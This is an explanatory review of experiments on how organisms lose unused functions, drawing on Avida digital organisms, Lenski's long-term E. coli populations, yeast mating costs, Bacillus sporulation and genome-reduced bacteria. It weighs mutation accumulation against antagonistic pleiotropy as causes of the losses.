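In *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski (2005) first started populations from a hand-written program that could copy itself but perform none of the nine operations, and gave extra running time for all nine. After 100,000 updates (an update is the time in which each program runs about 30 instructions), she took the most common program from each population. These ten generalists could perform between six and nine operations, always including EQU, and had between 59 and 124 instructions. The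 gain depended on rewarding simple operations as well as difficult ones, since Lenski's group had found earlier that EQU evolved only if simpler functions, which served as its building blocks, also brought extra running time.

Ostrowski then used each generalist to start ten new populations of 3,600 programs. In all 100 populations, only EQU now brought extra time, so the other operations were no longer selected for. A program could also now earn the reward every time it performed EQU. After another 100,000 updates, most populations did so tens or hundreds of times per life cycle, whereas their ancestors had done so once. All 100 had become fitter and performed a narrower range of operations, but only seven had lost every unrewarded function.

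### Putting a price on each lost function

In Avida, Ostrowski could reconstruct every step from the ancestor to the final program, so she didn't have to infer the cause of a loss from its timing. She ran each program in that lineage to measure its fitness in the EQU-only world, and compared it with its immediate parent's. She counted a loss as antagonistic pleiotropy if the step that disabled the function had raised fitness, and as mutation accumulation if the step was neutral or harmful.

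Her definition of antagonistic pleiotropy covered mutations that improved EQU while disrupting another operation that used the same code. It also covered mutations that raised fitness by stopping the program from wasting time on a computation that was no longer rewarded. The test therefore shows how often selection favoured a loss, but not which of these two reasons applied.

Across the 100 populations, 470 steps disabled at least one function for good. Of these, 167 raised fitness and 303 did not, so by simple count mutation accumulation caused almost two-thirds of the losses. But steps that disabled a function were more likely to raise fitness than steps that left all functions intact (36% compared with 24%). This pattern held in the descendants of eight of the ten ancestors, and the difference was statistically significant for seven.

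Ostrowski concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy was an important cause of the decay. The results support this, since chance alone would not make losses beneficial so often. But most losses in these populations brought no advantage, so selection didn't need to favour a loss for it to happen. An estimate of how many functions would survive therefore has to include both kinds of loss.

She repeated the experiment with lower and higher mutation rates, and adjusted the length of the runs so that about the same number of mutations would build up in each.

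| Mutations per program per copy | Length of run (updates) | Average losses per population that raised fitness | Average losses per population that were neutral or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1.92 | 2.76 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1.67 | 3.03 |
| 0.3 | 33,000 | 1.38 | 3.20 |

The total number of losses hardly changed as the mutation rate increased, but the share that raised fitness fell from 41% to 30%. When mutations are frequent, clonal interference is stronger and helpful mutations more often arise in programs that also carry harmful ones, so fewer helpful mutations spread. At all three rates, steps that disabled a function were still more likely than other steps to be beneficial for eight of the ten ancestors.

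Even the lowest of these mutation rates would be very high for bacteria. At the middle rate, one copy in ten carries a new mutation, and an average program has about 100 instructions. A function that depends on ten instructions of its own could therefore break in up to one copy in a hundred, ten thousand times as often as a gene that breaks once in a million generations. With only 3,600 programs, drift also outweighs any advantage smaller than about 0.03%. The high mutation rate and small population both favour mutation accumulation, so the balance between the two causes could be quite different in a flask of bacteria. Ostrowski makes the more general point that a digital system can test the logic of a theory, but only observation can establish which processes operate in a particular natural population.

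### Useless functions that survived

All ten populations descended from one ancestor, Ancestor3, kept both AND and OR, two of the simpler operations, though neither brought any extra time. To check whether mutations had lacked the time to break them, Ostrowski ran ten more populations from Ancestor3 with no reward for any function, including EQU. All ten lost every function. Mutations had therefore been frequent enough, and selection for EQU must have preserved AND and OR.

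She found out how by replacing the ancestors' instructions, one at a time, with a blank one that does nothing, and recording which operations the program could no longer perform. In Ancestor1, EQU needed every instruction that OR needed, so no single replacement could break OR and leave EQU working. All ten populations from Ancestor1 kept OR and lost most of their other unrewarded functions. Across all ten ancestors, functions with no instructions of their own were the most likely to survive, and the chance of survival dropped quickly as the number of unshared instructions rose. Lahti and colleagues had similarly predicted little or no decay in animal traits that share their machinery with a useful one.

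Some of the surviving functions became more frequent even though they brought no reward. One population descended from Ancestor2 evolved to perform EQU 96 times per life cycle, and it also performed NOT and OR-NOT 24 times each. Among the populations from that ancestor in which NOT survived, the number of times they performed NOT rose with the number of times they performed EQU, with a correlation of 0.98. These are correlated traits, meaning that selection for one increased the other because the same code produced both. Someone who observed only the final programs might reasonably but wrongly conclude that NOT was useful to them.

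Accidents of history partly determined which functions had this protection. All ten ancestors had evolved from the same hand-written program under the same rewards, but they had assembled EQU from different parts. Ancestor3's descendants kept AND and OR, while Ancestor2's often kept NOT and OR-NOT. Knowing which operation the environment rewarded would not have been enough to predict which others would survive. Ostrowski suggests that programs with heavily shared code might do better in a changing environment, where a useless function may become useful again, and programs with more separate parts in a stable one.

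Sharing code protected a function that no longer improved fitness. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, tested whether shared code would also protect a function that reduced fitness. They rewarded one of two overlapping functions and penalised the other. In most cases the populations evolved to keep the first and lose the second, because new mutations rebuilt the rewarded function without the shared code. Even strong overlap rarely prevented this separation for long.

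The protection also worked in only one direction for many pairs. Selection to increase one function often increased its partner, while selection to increase the partner led to the complete loss of the first. This may be because one function can depend on instructions that the other doesn't use. In Ancestor1, EQU needed every instruction that OR used, plus others. A mutation in one of those others could break EQU and leave OR working, so selection for OR alone would not protect EQU.

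In one pair of functions, EQU and AND, keeping the unused function could hold back the useful one. Selection for EQU kept AND in place in some populations even though AND was penalised. To lose AND, a population had to pass through intermediate programs that would normally have been less fit than the one it started with. The penalty on AND made those steps advantageous, and the populations that lost AND ended up better at EQU than those that kept both functions.

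## Twelve E. coli populations fed only glucose

Biologists cannot measure the effect of every mutation in a bacterium's ancestry, as Ostrowski did for her programs, but Lenski's frozen samples let them come close. They have used the samples to test how the twelve populations' ability to eat foods other than glucose changed, and they have disagreed about how much of it the bacteria lost and why.

### The loss of ribose use

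In *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations*, Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2001) worked out why all twelve populations lost the ability to use ribose within 2,000 generations. Cooper's thesis describes how he thawed samples from generations 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and spread the cells on plates where ribose users form pink colonies and other cells form red ones. By generation 500, cells that couldn't use ribose had taken over seven of the twelve populations. By generation 2,000, they made up at least 97% of every population.

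Deletions caused the loss of ribose use. In the ancestor, the six neighbouring genes for using ribose sit beside IS150, a piece of mobile DNA that can insert copies of itself elsewhere in the chromosome. The researchers examined one clone (the descendants of a single cell) from each population at generation 2,000. The eleven clones that couldn't use ribose all lacked a stretch of DNA that began exactly at the edge of IS150 and ended either among the ribose genes or just past them. The twelfth clone came from the small minority in its population that could still use ribose. The most likely explanation is that a new copy of IS150 was inserted further along the chromosome, and recombination between the two copies then deleted the DNA between them.

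To find out how often this happens, Cooper grew 56 cultures of the ancestor, each from about 50 cells, until they averaged 420 million cells. By then about one cell in 2,000 had lost the ability to use ribose. He estimated from that share that the loss rate was 54 in a million per cell per generation. Ordinary single-letter mutations would hit this region of 7,000 letters at a rate of about 3.5 in a million, and most of them would do no harm. IS150 therefore made the loss at least fifteen times as frequent as ordinary mutation would have.

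Cooper also tested whether losing the ability to use ribose was an advantage. Cells from the evolved populations carried many other mutations, so he isolated seven new mutants from the ancestor that could not use ribose and made each one compete with the ancestor in the experimental medium. The mutants were 1.4% fitter on average, with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. As a further check, the team restored the ribose genes to two of the mutants and built another strain by deleting the genes without using IS150. In every comparison, the strain that could not use ribose was fitter.

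So ribose use was not strictly an unselected function, since keeping it lowered fitness. Having less DNA to copy can't explain why losing it helped. At about two millionths per 1,000 letters, a 7,000-letter deletion would give an advantage of roughly 0.0014%, a thousandth of what Cooper measured. Mutants that had lost 2,000 letters also did as well as those that had lost 7,000. All the deletions removed the switch that turns the ribose genes on, so Cooper suspected that silencing the genes brought the benefit, but he couldn't explain how.

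### Why neutral loss could not have been so fast

These measurements can be used directly in the formulas for loss. A relative fitness of 1.014 means the mutant doubles 1.014 times while the ancestor doubles once. The log odds therefore rise by 0.014 × ln 2 per generation, so the selection coefficient *s* is about 0.0097. The loss-of-function rate *u* is 0.000054.

| What drives the loss | Generations until half the cells have lost ribose use |
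|---|---|
| Ordinary single-letter mutation alone | at least 198,000 |
| Mutation alone, at the measured rate | 12,800 |
| Selection alone, starting from one mutant cell | 1,800 |
| Selection alone, starting from the mutants present after the first day | 780 |
| Selection and continuing mutation together | 530 |

Mutation alone, even at the unusually high rate that IS150 causes, would have left only about 10% of cells unable to use ribose after 2,000 generations, but at least 97% had lost the ability. Cooper's thesis estimates that mutation alone would take 18,519 generations to cause the loss in half the cells. That estimate is too high because he used a base-2 logarithm instead of a natural one, but even the corrected time is far too long to explain the observed loss.

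Selection alone would also have been too slow if it had started from a single mutant. But mutants were already present after the first day's growth, and more kept arising. Counting the early and later mutants together gives about 530 generations, close to what happened in the flasks, where mutants had taken over more than half the populations by generation 500.

The formulas don't explain why the populations differed so much along the way. In a few of them, cells that could use ribose became more common again for a while. During this period, each population acquired several mutations that raised fitness by about 10% each, far more than the 1.4% from losing ribose use. When one of these mutations arose in a cell that could still use ribose, its descendants briefly outcompeted the deletion mutants, and when one arose in a deletion mutant, the deletion spread with it. Ribose use therefore disappeared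 through a combination of a high mutation rate, a small direct advantage to losing it, and hitchhiking.

The same loss has occurred elsewhere. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* describes a separate population, adapted to glucose medium, in which a large deletion in the ribose genes spread to every cell. Some other laboratory strains of *E. coli* B, the type Lenski used, can't grow on ribose either. Cooper suggested that they lost the ability in the same way while being grown in laboratories.

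### Broad losses on other foods

Ribose use was the only ability that all twelve populations lost almost completely. To look for less obvious losses, Cooper used commercial plates with 95 wells. Each well holds a different food, such as a sugar or an amino acid, and a dye that changes colour as cells respire, or break food down for energy. After 10,000 generations, total respiration across the foods was about 15% lower than the ancestor's.

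In a further analysis, published with Lenski in 2000, Cooper tested three clones from each population at generations 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000. He kept the 64 foods that gave reliable readings and set a very strict statistical threshold to limit false positives from so many tests. The populations as a group respired less on nine foods by generation 2,000, and on 16 at both generation 10,000 and generation 20,000.

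These losses fit the pattern theory predicts for side effects of adaptation. They came early, when fitness on glucose was rising fastest, and the replicate populations tended to lose the same functions.

Results from the mutator populations seemed to confirm this. Three populations had become mutators by generation 8,500, yet by generation 20,000 they had lost only slightly more function than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing three populations with eight could have missed a moderate difference, but hardly one as large as the hundredfold difference in mutation rate.

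There may have been fewer separate mutations than parallel losses. Three of the foods on which respiration fell by generation 10,000 were pairs of amino acids that enter the cell through the same transporter, so one mutation affecting the transporter could have reduced the use of all three. Cooper thought the same might be true of lactose, galactose and melibiose, and that relatively few mutations in each population caused much of the decline.

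The flasks stay at 37 °C, so the bacteria no longer need to tolerate other temperatures. Cooper also measured how fast they grew at nine temperatures. Growth improved at moderate temperatures and worsened at the extremes, and most of the change occurred in the first 2,000 generations. At generation 20,000, the three mutator populations grew more slowly than the others at 40 to 42 °C. They had already been slower at generation 2,000, before any of them became a mutator, so the mutations they accumulated as mutators may not explain the difference.

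Cooper's 2014 commentary adds an argument based on the mutation rate. The ancestor acquires about one mutation per thousand genome copies, so a lineage would collect around two neutral mutations in 2,000 generations and twenty in 20,000, anywhere in the genome. A lineage with normal DNA repair could hardly lose many abilities so early through neutral damage alone, and it would be even less likely to lose the same ones as the other populations.

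### Measuring growth instead of respiration

The argument from side effects was sound if the bacteria really had lost many abilities by generation 20,000. Leiby and Marx first repeated the respiration tests and got much the same results as Cooper. They also extended the tests to generation 50,000, and the results made them doubt the method. Respiration on glucose had fallen too, although the populations' competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70% by generation 20,000. One population had evolved to eat citrate, another ingredient of the medium, yet its respiration on citrate was no different from that of populations that couldn't eat it.

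They therefore measured growth directly. They grew each strain in shaken plates, using the experiment's own medium without the citrate and with a single other food in place of the glucose, and recorded how cloudy each culture became over up to 48 hours. These conditions were closer to those in Lenski's shaken flasks than the respiration test's were, because that test used still plates, in which cells can run short of oxygen. Growth rate is also the single measurement that best matches competitive fitness in the flasks.

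The two methods often disagreed. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells respired but did not grow, and in another 11 they grew without measurable respiration. Even after Leiby and Marx removed those cases, respiration explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate (R² = 0.18).

They concluded that the evolved cells had become worse at changing the colour of the dye, whatever the food. The respiration test could therefore have misled Cooper and Lenski, because a general drop in the dye reaction lowers the readings on many foods at once in every population that has it. If the drop occurs early, it produces the broad, early and parallel declines that Cooper and Lenski had reasonably taken as evidence for side effects of adaptation.

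Growth rates gave a different picture. Leiby and Marx mostly tested foods on which respiration had fallen in parallel, so their choice should have favoured finding losses. At generation 20,000 they nevertheless found 165 cases in which a strain grew faster than the ancestor and 99 in which it grew more slowly or not at all. By generation 50,000 there were 119 gains and 167 losses. The losses were concentrated in mutators:

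| | Faster than ancestor, generation 20,000 | Slower, generation 20,000 | Faster, generation 50,000 | Slower, generation 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| Other strains | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
| All strains | 165 | 99 | 119 | 167 |

At generation 20,000, 47% of the results for mutators were losses, compared with 33% for the other strains. By generation 50,000 the figures were 75% and 39%. More populations had become mutators by then, so the two groups don't contain the same strains at both times. But five of the seven mutator strains at generation 50,000 grew more slowly than the ancestor on almost every alternative food. One of the two exceptions had become a mutator late. The other belonged to a lineage that lives partly on material from dead cells, so it still had a use for several of these foods.

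Leiby and Marx also tested whether the missing citrate had caused the slower growth, because some strains grow worse without it even though they can't eat it. Adding citrate helped in some cases, but the mutators still had significantly more losses than the other strains.

### What the mutators' proteins were like

A mutator's genome accumulates many mutations. Leiby and Marx note that sequencing of one population had found 627 single-letter mutations by generation 40,000, of which 513 changed an amino acid in a protein. Most such changes are neutral or slightly harmful, and the harmful ones often make the protein less stable, so that it loses its shape more easily.

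Proteins hold their shape better in cooler conditions, so if a mutator was growing badly because its proteins had become unstable, it should do better at 30 °C than at 37 °C, compared with the ancestor. At generation 50,000, the mutators did better at the lower temperature in 98 cases and worse in 37, while the other strains did better in 56 and worse in 57. Cooling also restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator had completely stopped growing on a food at 37 °C, but in only 6 of 23 such cases among the other strains.

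The mutators became sensitive to heat only later, as damage built up. If broken DNA repair had itself caused the sensitivity, it should have appeared as soon as a population became a mutator, but at generation 20,000 mutators were no more sensitive than other strains. Many functions seem to have weakened before they failed, so a population that cannot use a food at its normal temperature may still have most of the machinery for it.

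One result doesn't fit the simplest version of mutation accumulation, in which functions that depend on more DNA decay faster. Leiby and Marx used a computer model of *E. coli*'s metabolism to estimate how many letters of DNA the cell needs for each food but not for glucose. Among the strains whose growth on a food had slowed, this number had no significant relationship to how much it had slowed. Growth on foods that the cell processes much as it does glucose was no better preserved than growth on others. Leiby and Marx suggest that important mutations may have been in genes that regulate metabolism, which the model leaves out, or that some of the foods may have been present in the flasks.

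### Better growth on foods nobody supplied

The losses are easier to explain than the gains, because nobody had added any of these foods except citrate for decades. Leiby and Marx thought it very unlikely that neutral mutations had improved growth by chance. If they had, mutators should have gained more than other strains, and the gains should have increased between generations 20,000 and 50,000, but neither happened.

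A better explanation is that the ability to use these foods is a correlated trait, meaning that it improves when selection favours growth on glucose. Some mutations help cells live in a shaken flask whatever they eat, for example by adapting them to the trace metals in the medium. Others improve the system that imports glucose, which also imports several other sugars. Antagonistic pleiotropy is therefore only one kind of side effect. In the first 20,000 generations, the side effects of adapting to glucose were more often helpful than harmful on the foods that Leiby and Marx tested.

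Competition in other conditions showed the same mixture. Cooper competed clones from generation 10,000 against the ancestor in media with a tenth or ten times the usual glucose, in glucose medium with bile salts (detergents that kill most bacteria from outside the gut), and in a rich broth with almost no simple sugars. Fitness had often improved. In the broth, clones from the same population hardly differed, but the differences among populations were large and statistically significant (Cooper 2002, *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. X*). Some populations did worse than the ancestor in broth, although all twelve had spent 10,000 generations adapting to the same medium.

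### What remains of the first explanation

In his commentary, Cooper accepted most of the new findings. He agreed that respiration is a less reliable guide to fitness than growth rate, that there had been fewer harmful side effects than he had thought, and that mutation accumulation had turned the mutators into glucose specialists. He also expected that populations with normal DNA repair would take much longer to show the same decay.

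He still held that side effects best explained the early losses, and part of his evidence does not depend on the dye. Direct competition showed that losing ribose use was an advantage, so chance decay can't explain it. Growth on maltose declined or stopped in many populations, and Leiby and Marx accept this as a likely case of antagonistic pleiotropy. The evidence for losses at high and low temperatures doesn't depend on the dye either, because Cooper measured growth rate at those temperatures from the start.

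Leiby and Marx point out that side effects need not be early or parallel, although both sides had used those patterns as evidence. Parallel losses are likely only if replicate populations acquire the same helpful mutations, which often didn't happen. Of 14 genes that researchers had checked in every population by generation 20,000, three had mutated in all twelve and two more in a majority. The same mutation can also have different effects in cells with different histories. A mutation that raises fitness only slightly may still badly damage an unused function, so side effects could continue long after adaptation has slowed. The 52 losses among strains with normal DNA repair at generation 50,000 could be side effects of this kind, neutral damage or both.

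The mutators provide the strongest evidence for neutral decay, as long as they didn't also adapt faster than the other populations. Cooper found no significant difference in fitness between the two groups at generation 20,000, but most of the mutators' extra losses came after that.

### One environment and twelve populations

Lenski and Travisano (1994), in *Dynamics of adaptation and diversification*, found that the populations diverged significantly in cell size and fitness over 10,000 generations under identical conditions. A biologist studying only one population could not have known which of its changes were typical.

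But the twelve populations also share the peculiarities of their common ancestor, which had IS150 next to its ribose genes. A strain without it there would have lost ribose use much more slowly, if the advantage of losing it were the same, because the necessary mutations would have been rarer. Repeating the experiment with the same strain would not reveal this. Researchers also did not choose which populations became mutators, so the mutators may have differed from the others before their DNA repair failed. That is why the temperature results needed checking against earlier samples.

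A constant supply of glucose also relaxes selection on fewer functions than one might expect. Cooper recalls a colleague confidently predicting that the bacteria would discard whatever they didn't use. But a cell that receives only glucose has to make all its amino acids, fats and other components from it, so the genes for making them remain under strong selection. Some of the reactions that break down other foods use the same intermediate chemicals, so selection may preserve those reactions too.

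Glucose was not quite the only food, because the bacteria release acetate as they grow and can eat it later. By generation 50,000 they released about twice as much as the ancestor. Growth on acetate was also the most widespread improvement that Leiby and Marx found at generation 20,000. Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, explain how acetate allowed different types of bacteria to live together in one flask for more than 14,000 generations. Cells that grow faster on glucose release more acetate but take longer to start eating it when the glucose runs out, so a slower-growing type can survive by switching to acetate sooner. The ability to eat acetate would have seemed unused to anyone who looked only at the medium's ingredients.

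## Laboratory tests of what speeds, prevents and reverses loss

Lenski kept the food, the population size and the ancestor almost identical in all twelve flasks, so we cannot learn from his experiment alone how much each of them affects the speed of loss. Other laboratories have varied such conditions, and some have tried to restore a missing function.

### Bottlenecks of one cell

Experimenters can strengthen the effect of chance by spreading bacteria on a plate, picking one colony at random and spreading its cells on a new plate. A colony grows from a single cell, so each transfer passes the population through one cell. If the population doubles 25 times before the next transfer, its effective size is about 12, because effective size depends mostly on the generations when numbers are lowest. Chance then outweighs any fitness advantage or disadvantage below about 8%.

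Ochman's *Genomes on the shrink* discusses an experiment in which Nilsson and colleagues put *Salmonella enterica*, a relative of *E. coli*, through bottlenecks like these. Their 60 lines lacked *mutS*, a DNA repair gene, so all were mutators. Four lines lost large pieces of DNA, the longest about 173,000 letters. A single deletion of this kind can remove about 5% of a bacterium's genes.

Nilsson's team estimated that *Salmonella* with normal DNA repair loses an average of 0.05 letters of DNA per generation, or about 1,000 letters every 20,000 generations, and that the mutators lose about 50 times as much. But the deletions the team mapped ranged from about 1,000 to 202,000 letters, so a line may lose nothing for a long time and then lose a block of genes at once.

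*Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* describes the same unevenness in two lines of *E. coli* that evolved under strong drift. One line lost only 3,106 DNA letters across 62 deletions. The other lost 38,355 letters across 41 deletions, almost all of them in a single deletion that removed 42 genes. The reported rates imply that both lines had gone through about 5,200 generations.

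Bottlenecks do not remove selection entirely, because cells in a colony compete before anyone picks it. In *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer of Streptococcus pneumoniae*, each line passed through a single colony every day, yet the lines' average fitness rose because they adapted to surviving in colonies that had stopped growing. In one line, a mutation that helped cells grow on plates greatly slowed their growth in broth. A line meant to evolve by drift can therefore lose an ability as a side effect of selection.

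Researchers have kept *Sodalis glossinidius*, a bacterium that lives in tsetse flies, in laboratory culture for ten years, or about 300 transfers and on the order of 10,000 generations. *Laboratory evolution drives continued genome degradation in the facultative tsetse symbiont* reports a large deletion and several newly broken genes. It is hard to tell whether drift or selection caused these losses. The bottlenecks at each transfer favoured drift, but the time the cells spent without fresh food between transfers could have selected for losing abilities they didn't need there. Separating the two would take replicate cultures with different intervals between transfers.

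### Deletions that give an advantage

Selection can remove genes much faster in large populations. *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations* followed the bacterium *Methylobacterium extorquens* for 1,500 generations. By then, 80% of the populations had lost nearly the same part of a megaplasmid, a large piece of DNA separate from the main chromosome. The largest deletions removed 10% of the genome. Accessory genes are those that only some strains of a species carry, so it is not surprising that cells could live without them.

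No such deletions appeared in a separate experiment that used bottlenecks to weaken selection. When the researchers recreated the deletions, the cells were fitter in the conditions where the deletions had evolved and did worse in others.

Having less DNA to copy gives too small an advantage to explain this. Losing 10% of a genome the size of *E. coli*'s would give an advantage of only about 0.1%, so the benefit must have come mainly from losing particular genes.

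*Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria* measured deletion rates in *Salmonella* and tested whether deletions spread. The rates differed more than 200-fold between regions of the chromosome. After 1,000 generations in rich medium, some deletions had taken over populations that began with normal DNA repair. The researchers then made the same deletions in unevolved bacteria, which became substantially fitter.

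Differences in deletion rate matter much less when losing the genes raises fitness. Suppose that one region is lost at a rate of one in 100 million per generation and another 200 times as often. If neither loss affects fitness, the second region disappears 200 times as fast. If each loss brings a 2% advantage, the formula for selected loss gives about 725 generations for the first region and 460 for the second. This assumes that the population is large enough to produce the rarer mutants from the start.

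Deliberate attempts to improve bacteria by removing DNA have had less success. In *Exploring the fitness benefits of genome reduction in Escherichia coli*, Vernyik, Karcagi and colleagues (2020) wrote that no one had convincingly made cells grow better by deleting superfluous DNA. They suspected that engineers knew too little about how genes interact to choose the right deletions, so they tried successive random deletions combined with selection. Many deletions are harmful in evolving populations too, but selection removes their carriers, so the deletions that biologists find there are less harmful than average.

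### An idle system that keeps running

Baker's yeast can reproduce without mating, and laboratory yeast that does so for a long time often becomes sterile. Lang, Murray and Botstein (2009), in *The cost of gene expression underlies a fitness trade-off in yeast*, tested whether sterility was an advantage.

Yeast has two mating types, and each releases a pheromone, a chemical signal that makes cells of the other type stop dividing and prepare to mate. Lang and colleagues spread cells on plates that contained the pheromone, where only sterile mutants that did not respond to it could form colonies. They grew these mutants in competition with a fluorescent strain and counted both kinds every 12 hours for a day and a half. After they excluded clones with clear growth defects, the mutants had an average advantage of 1.5% per generation, compared with 0.1% for cells not selected for sterility.

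Lang and colleagues deleted five genes, one at a time, and identified the cause from differences in the mutants' fitness. All five deletions disrupt mating, but only three also stop a weak signal that keeps the mating genes partly switched on even when no partner is nearby.

| Deleted gene | Normal role in mating | Effect on the idle mating genes | Growth advantage per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
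| *STE2* | detects the pheromone | remain on | −0.05% |
| *FAR1* | stops the cell dividing | remain on | 0.25% (not statistically significant) |
| *STE12* | switches on the mating genes | turned down | 0.80% |
| *STE4* | passes on the signal | turned down | 1.31% |
| *STE7* | passes on the signal | turned down | 1.67% |

Cells that lost the ability to mate gained an advantage only if they also stopped making the proteins for mating. The fittest sterile mutants had reduced activity in 23 genes and grew about 2% faster. That is roughly 0.1% per gene, so the effect of silencing any one of them would have been too small for the experiment to detect.

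These competition tests were short, but theory suggests what would happen over a longer period. If mutations cause sterility at a rate of one in a million per generation and sterile mutants have a 2% advantage, half the population would be sterile after about 500 generations. Without that advantage, it would take about 690,000 generations.

### Spores in a medium where no one starves

The spore-forming bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* allows a more direct comparison between neutral and selected loss. *Increased Fitness and Alteration of Metabolic Pathways during Bacillus subtilis Evolution* (Maughan and Nicholson, 2011) describes five populations that evolved for 6,000 generations in a rich medium containing glucose, which prevented the cells from making spores. Three eventually lost the ability to make spores completely, and the other two kept only a little of it.

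To find out why, Maughan, Masel and colleagues compared the loss with computer simulations and statistical models in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* (2007). Random damage alone was enough to explain the loss in four of the five populations, and they found evidence that selection had sped it up in only one.

Neutral loss could happen within 6,000 generations because spore formation depends on many genes, so mutations break it often. Half a population would lose the ability in that time if mutations broke it at a rate of about one in 8,700 per generation. This rate would result if 115 genes were essential and each broke once in a million generations.

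Between generations 1,000 and 2,000, variants that formed small colonies took over four of the five populations. Brown, Fishwick and colleagues found that a strain from after one of these takeovers could no longer form spores, take up DNA, swim or make several nutrients for itself, yet it competed better than its ancestor. A broken spore gene could have spread along with beneficial mutations in the same cells, making a neutral loss look as though selection had favoured it.

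An earlier study, *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis* (2006), found that every population in both test environments lost the ability to grow in minimal medium, where cells must make almost all their own components. Selection explained the pattern of loss in one environment, but the cause in the other remained unclear.

The ability to form spores declines much faster when cells keep starting to use it. In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) let replicate cultures run short of food and then regularly gave them fresh medium. They expected cells that responded by forming spores to be at a disadvantage. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling until the experiment ended at the eleventh. The replicates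 changed in similar ways in behaviour and genes, which suggests selection.

A likely reason is that a cell cannot reverse spore formation once it has begun. *Genomic Signatures of Strain Selection and Enhancement in Bacillus atrophaeus var. globigii* argues that mutants which delay the process can use the remaining food while their neighbours make spores. Nine of 38 mutations in laboratory lineages of a related species were in genes that regulate spore formation or the cells' response to running out of food. Regulatory genes of all kinds make up less than 5% of the *B. subtilis* genome.

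The outcome also depends on the details of the medium. In *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication*, another strain of *B. subtilis* went through repeated transfers in a different rich medium and could still form spores. Karakoç and colleagues consider the relative importance of neutral and selected loss unresolved for spore-forming bacteria in general. The laboratory results suggest there may be no single answer. Where glucose kept the sporulation system off, random damage could explain most of the losses, but where cells kept using the system at the wrong time, the ability to form spores declined within a few transfers.

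### A genome with little left to lose

One might expect an organism that has lost nearly all its spare genes to have trouble evolving further. Researchers made such an organism from the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*. *Trimming the genomic fat* explains that they interrupted genes at random with mobile pieces of DNA to see which ones the cell could do without.

Their first design did not produce a living cell. They had to keep some genes whose loss would slow growth without killing the cell, and at least one of each pair of genes that could stand in for each other. The final version had 428 fewer genes than the starting cell and about half as much DNA. It took about 180 minutes to double, compared with 60 for the starting cell.

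*Evolution of a minimal cell* (Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a minimal cell, made by removing genes from a larger one, evolved for 2,000 generations and was compared with the original. Removing the genes had lowered the cell's fitness by more than 50%, but the population regained the lost fitness during the experiment. Both kinds of cell mutated at the same rate, the highest recorded for any bacterium.

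A similar recovery occurred in *E. coli* after researchers slowed its growth by deleting part of its genome. In *Experimental evolution for the recovery of growth loss due to genome reduction*, the improvement in growth was highly significant in eight of nine separate lineages. The gains came quickly at first and then more slowly, as in Lenski's flasks.

The deleted genes did not come back in either experiment. The cells became better at growing in their one environment with the genes they still had. A population can therefore regain all of its fitness without regaining any of its lost abilities. The minimal cell had few dispensable functions left, so most mutations that broke a gene would harm the cell, and selection would tend to remove them.

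### What keeps an unused function

A function can survive long periods without use if it is valuable enough when a need for it returns. Lang and colleagues measured this trade-off with two versions of a yeast gene called *GPA1*. One version keeps the mating genes more active. Its carriers did about 30% better in each round of mating but lost about 1% per generation in growth. If a trait costs *c* per generation and brings a benefit *m* each time it is used, the two balance when the gap between uses is

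*T* = *m*/*c* = 0.30/0.01 = 30 generations

The version that invests in mating spreads if mating is more frequent than that, and the faster-growing version spreads if it is less frequent. Both versions can mate, so the calculation shows how much a population will invest in a function, not whether it will keep the function at all. A sterile cell does even worse than the faster-growing version in a round of mating, because it leaves no mated offspring.

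More recent work in a distant relative, fission yeast, found a similar trade-off. *Context-dependent activation and evolutionary buffering of a mating pheromone in fission yeast* tested 19 variants of a pheromone over five rounds of competition. Most became more common on a medium that triggers mating and less common on a rich medium where cells only divide.

Organisms can reduce the disadvantage of a rarely used function by running it only when it is likely to help. *Sensory input attenuation allows predictive sexual response in yeast* reports that baker's yeast adjusts its mating system to the proportion of potential partners nearby. Cells that had switched the system on beforehand outcompeted others in mating, but switching it on slowed their growth, especially at higher doses of the signal. By the formula above, the less a function slows growth between uses, the longer the gap between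 uses can be before selection favors losing it.

A function is also less likely to be lost if it shares parts with a useful one, as the Avida programs showed. Outside the laboratory, *Environmental stress leads to genome streamlining* found signs of the same effect in a soil bacterium. Strains from hotter, drier, more acidic or saltier soils had between 4.8% and 9.5% fewer genes. Along most of these gradients, genes that link several networks were more likely to be kept, and genes with close substitutes were more likely to be lost. These are correlations, but they agree with the Avida results.

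The protection lasts only while at least one of the functions that share a part is still useful. Once a cell needs none of them, one deletion can remove them all. Many bacteria, for example, have a single protein called RpoN that helps switch on several sets of genes. In *Experimental Evolution of Campylobacter jejuni Leads to Loss of Motility*, a gut bacterium lost its ability to swim during serial transfer, and its deletions included the *rpoN* gene.

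Cells can also keep a burdensome function by silencing its genes. *Salmonella* has genes for invading a host's cells, which are a burden in a laboratory flask. A protein called H-NS normally binds to these and other genes that the bacterium probably acquired from other species, and keeps them mostly off. *Silencing by H-NS Potentiated the Evolution of Salmonella* describes six lineages that lacked H-NS and evolved for 30 days. Five of them lost between 10,000 and 50,000 DNA letters from the region that holds the invasion genes. The five deletions had different endpoints but all removed the same central part. The sixth lineage had no mutation in that region.

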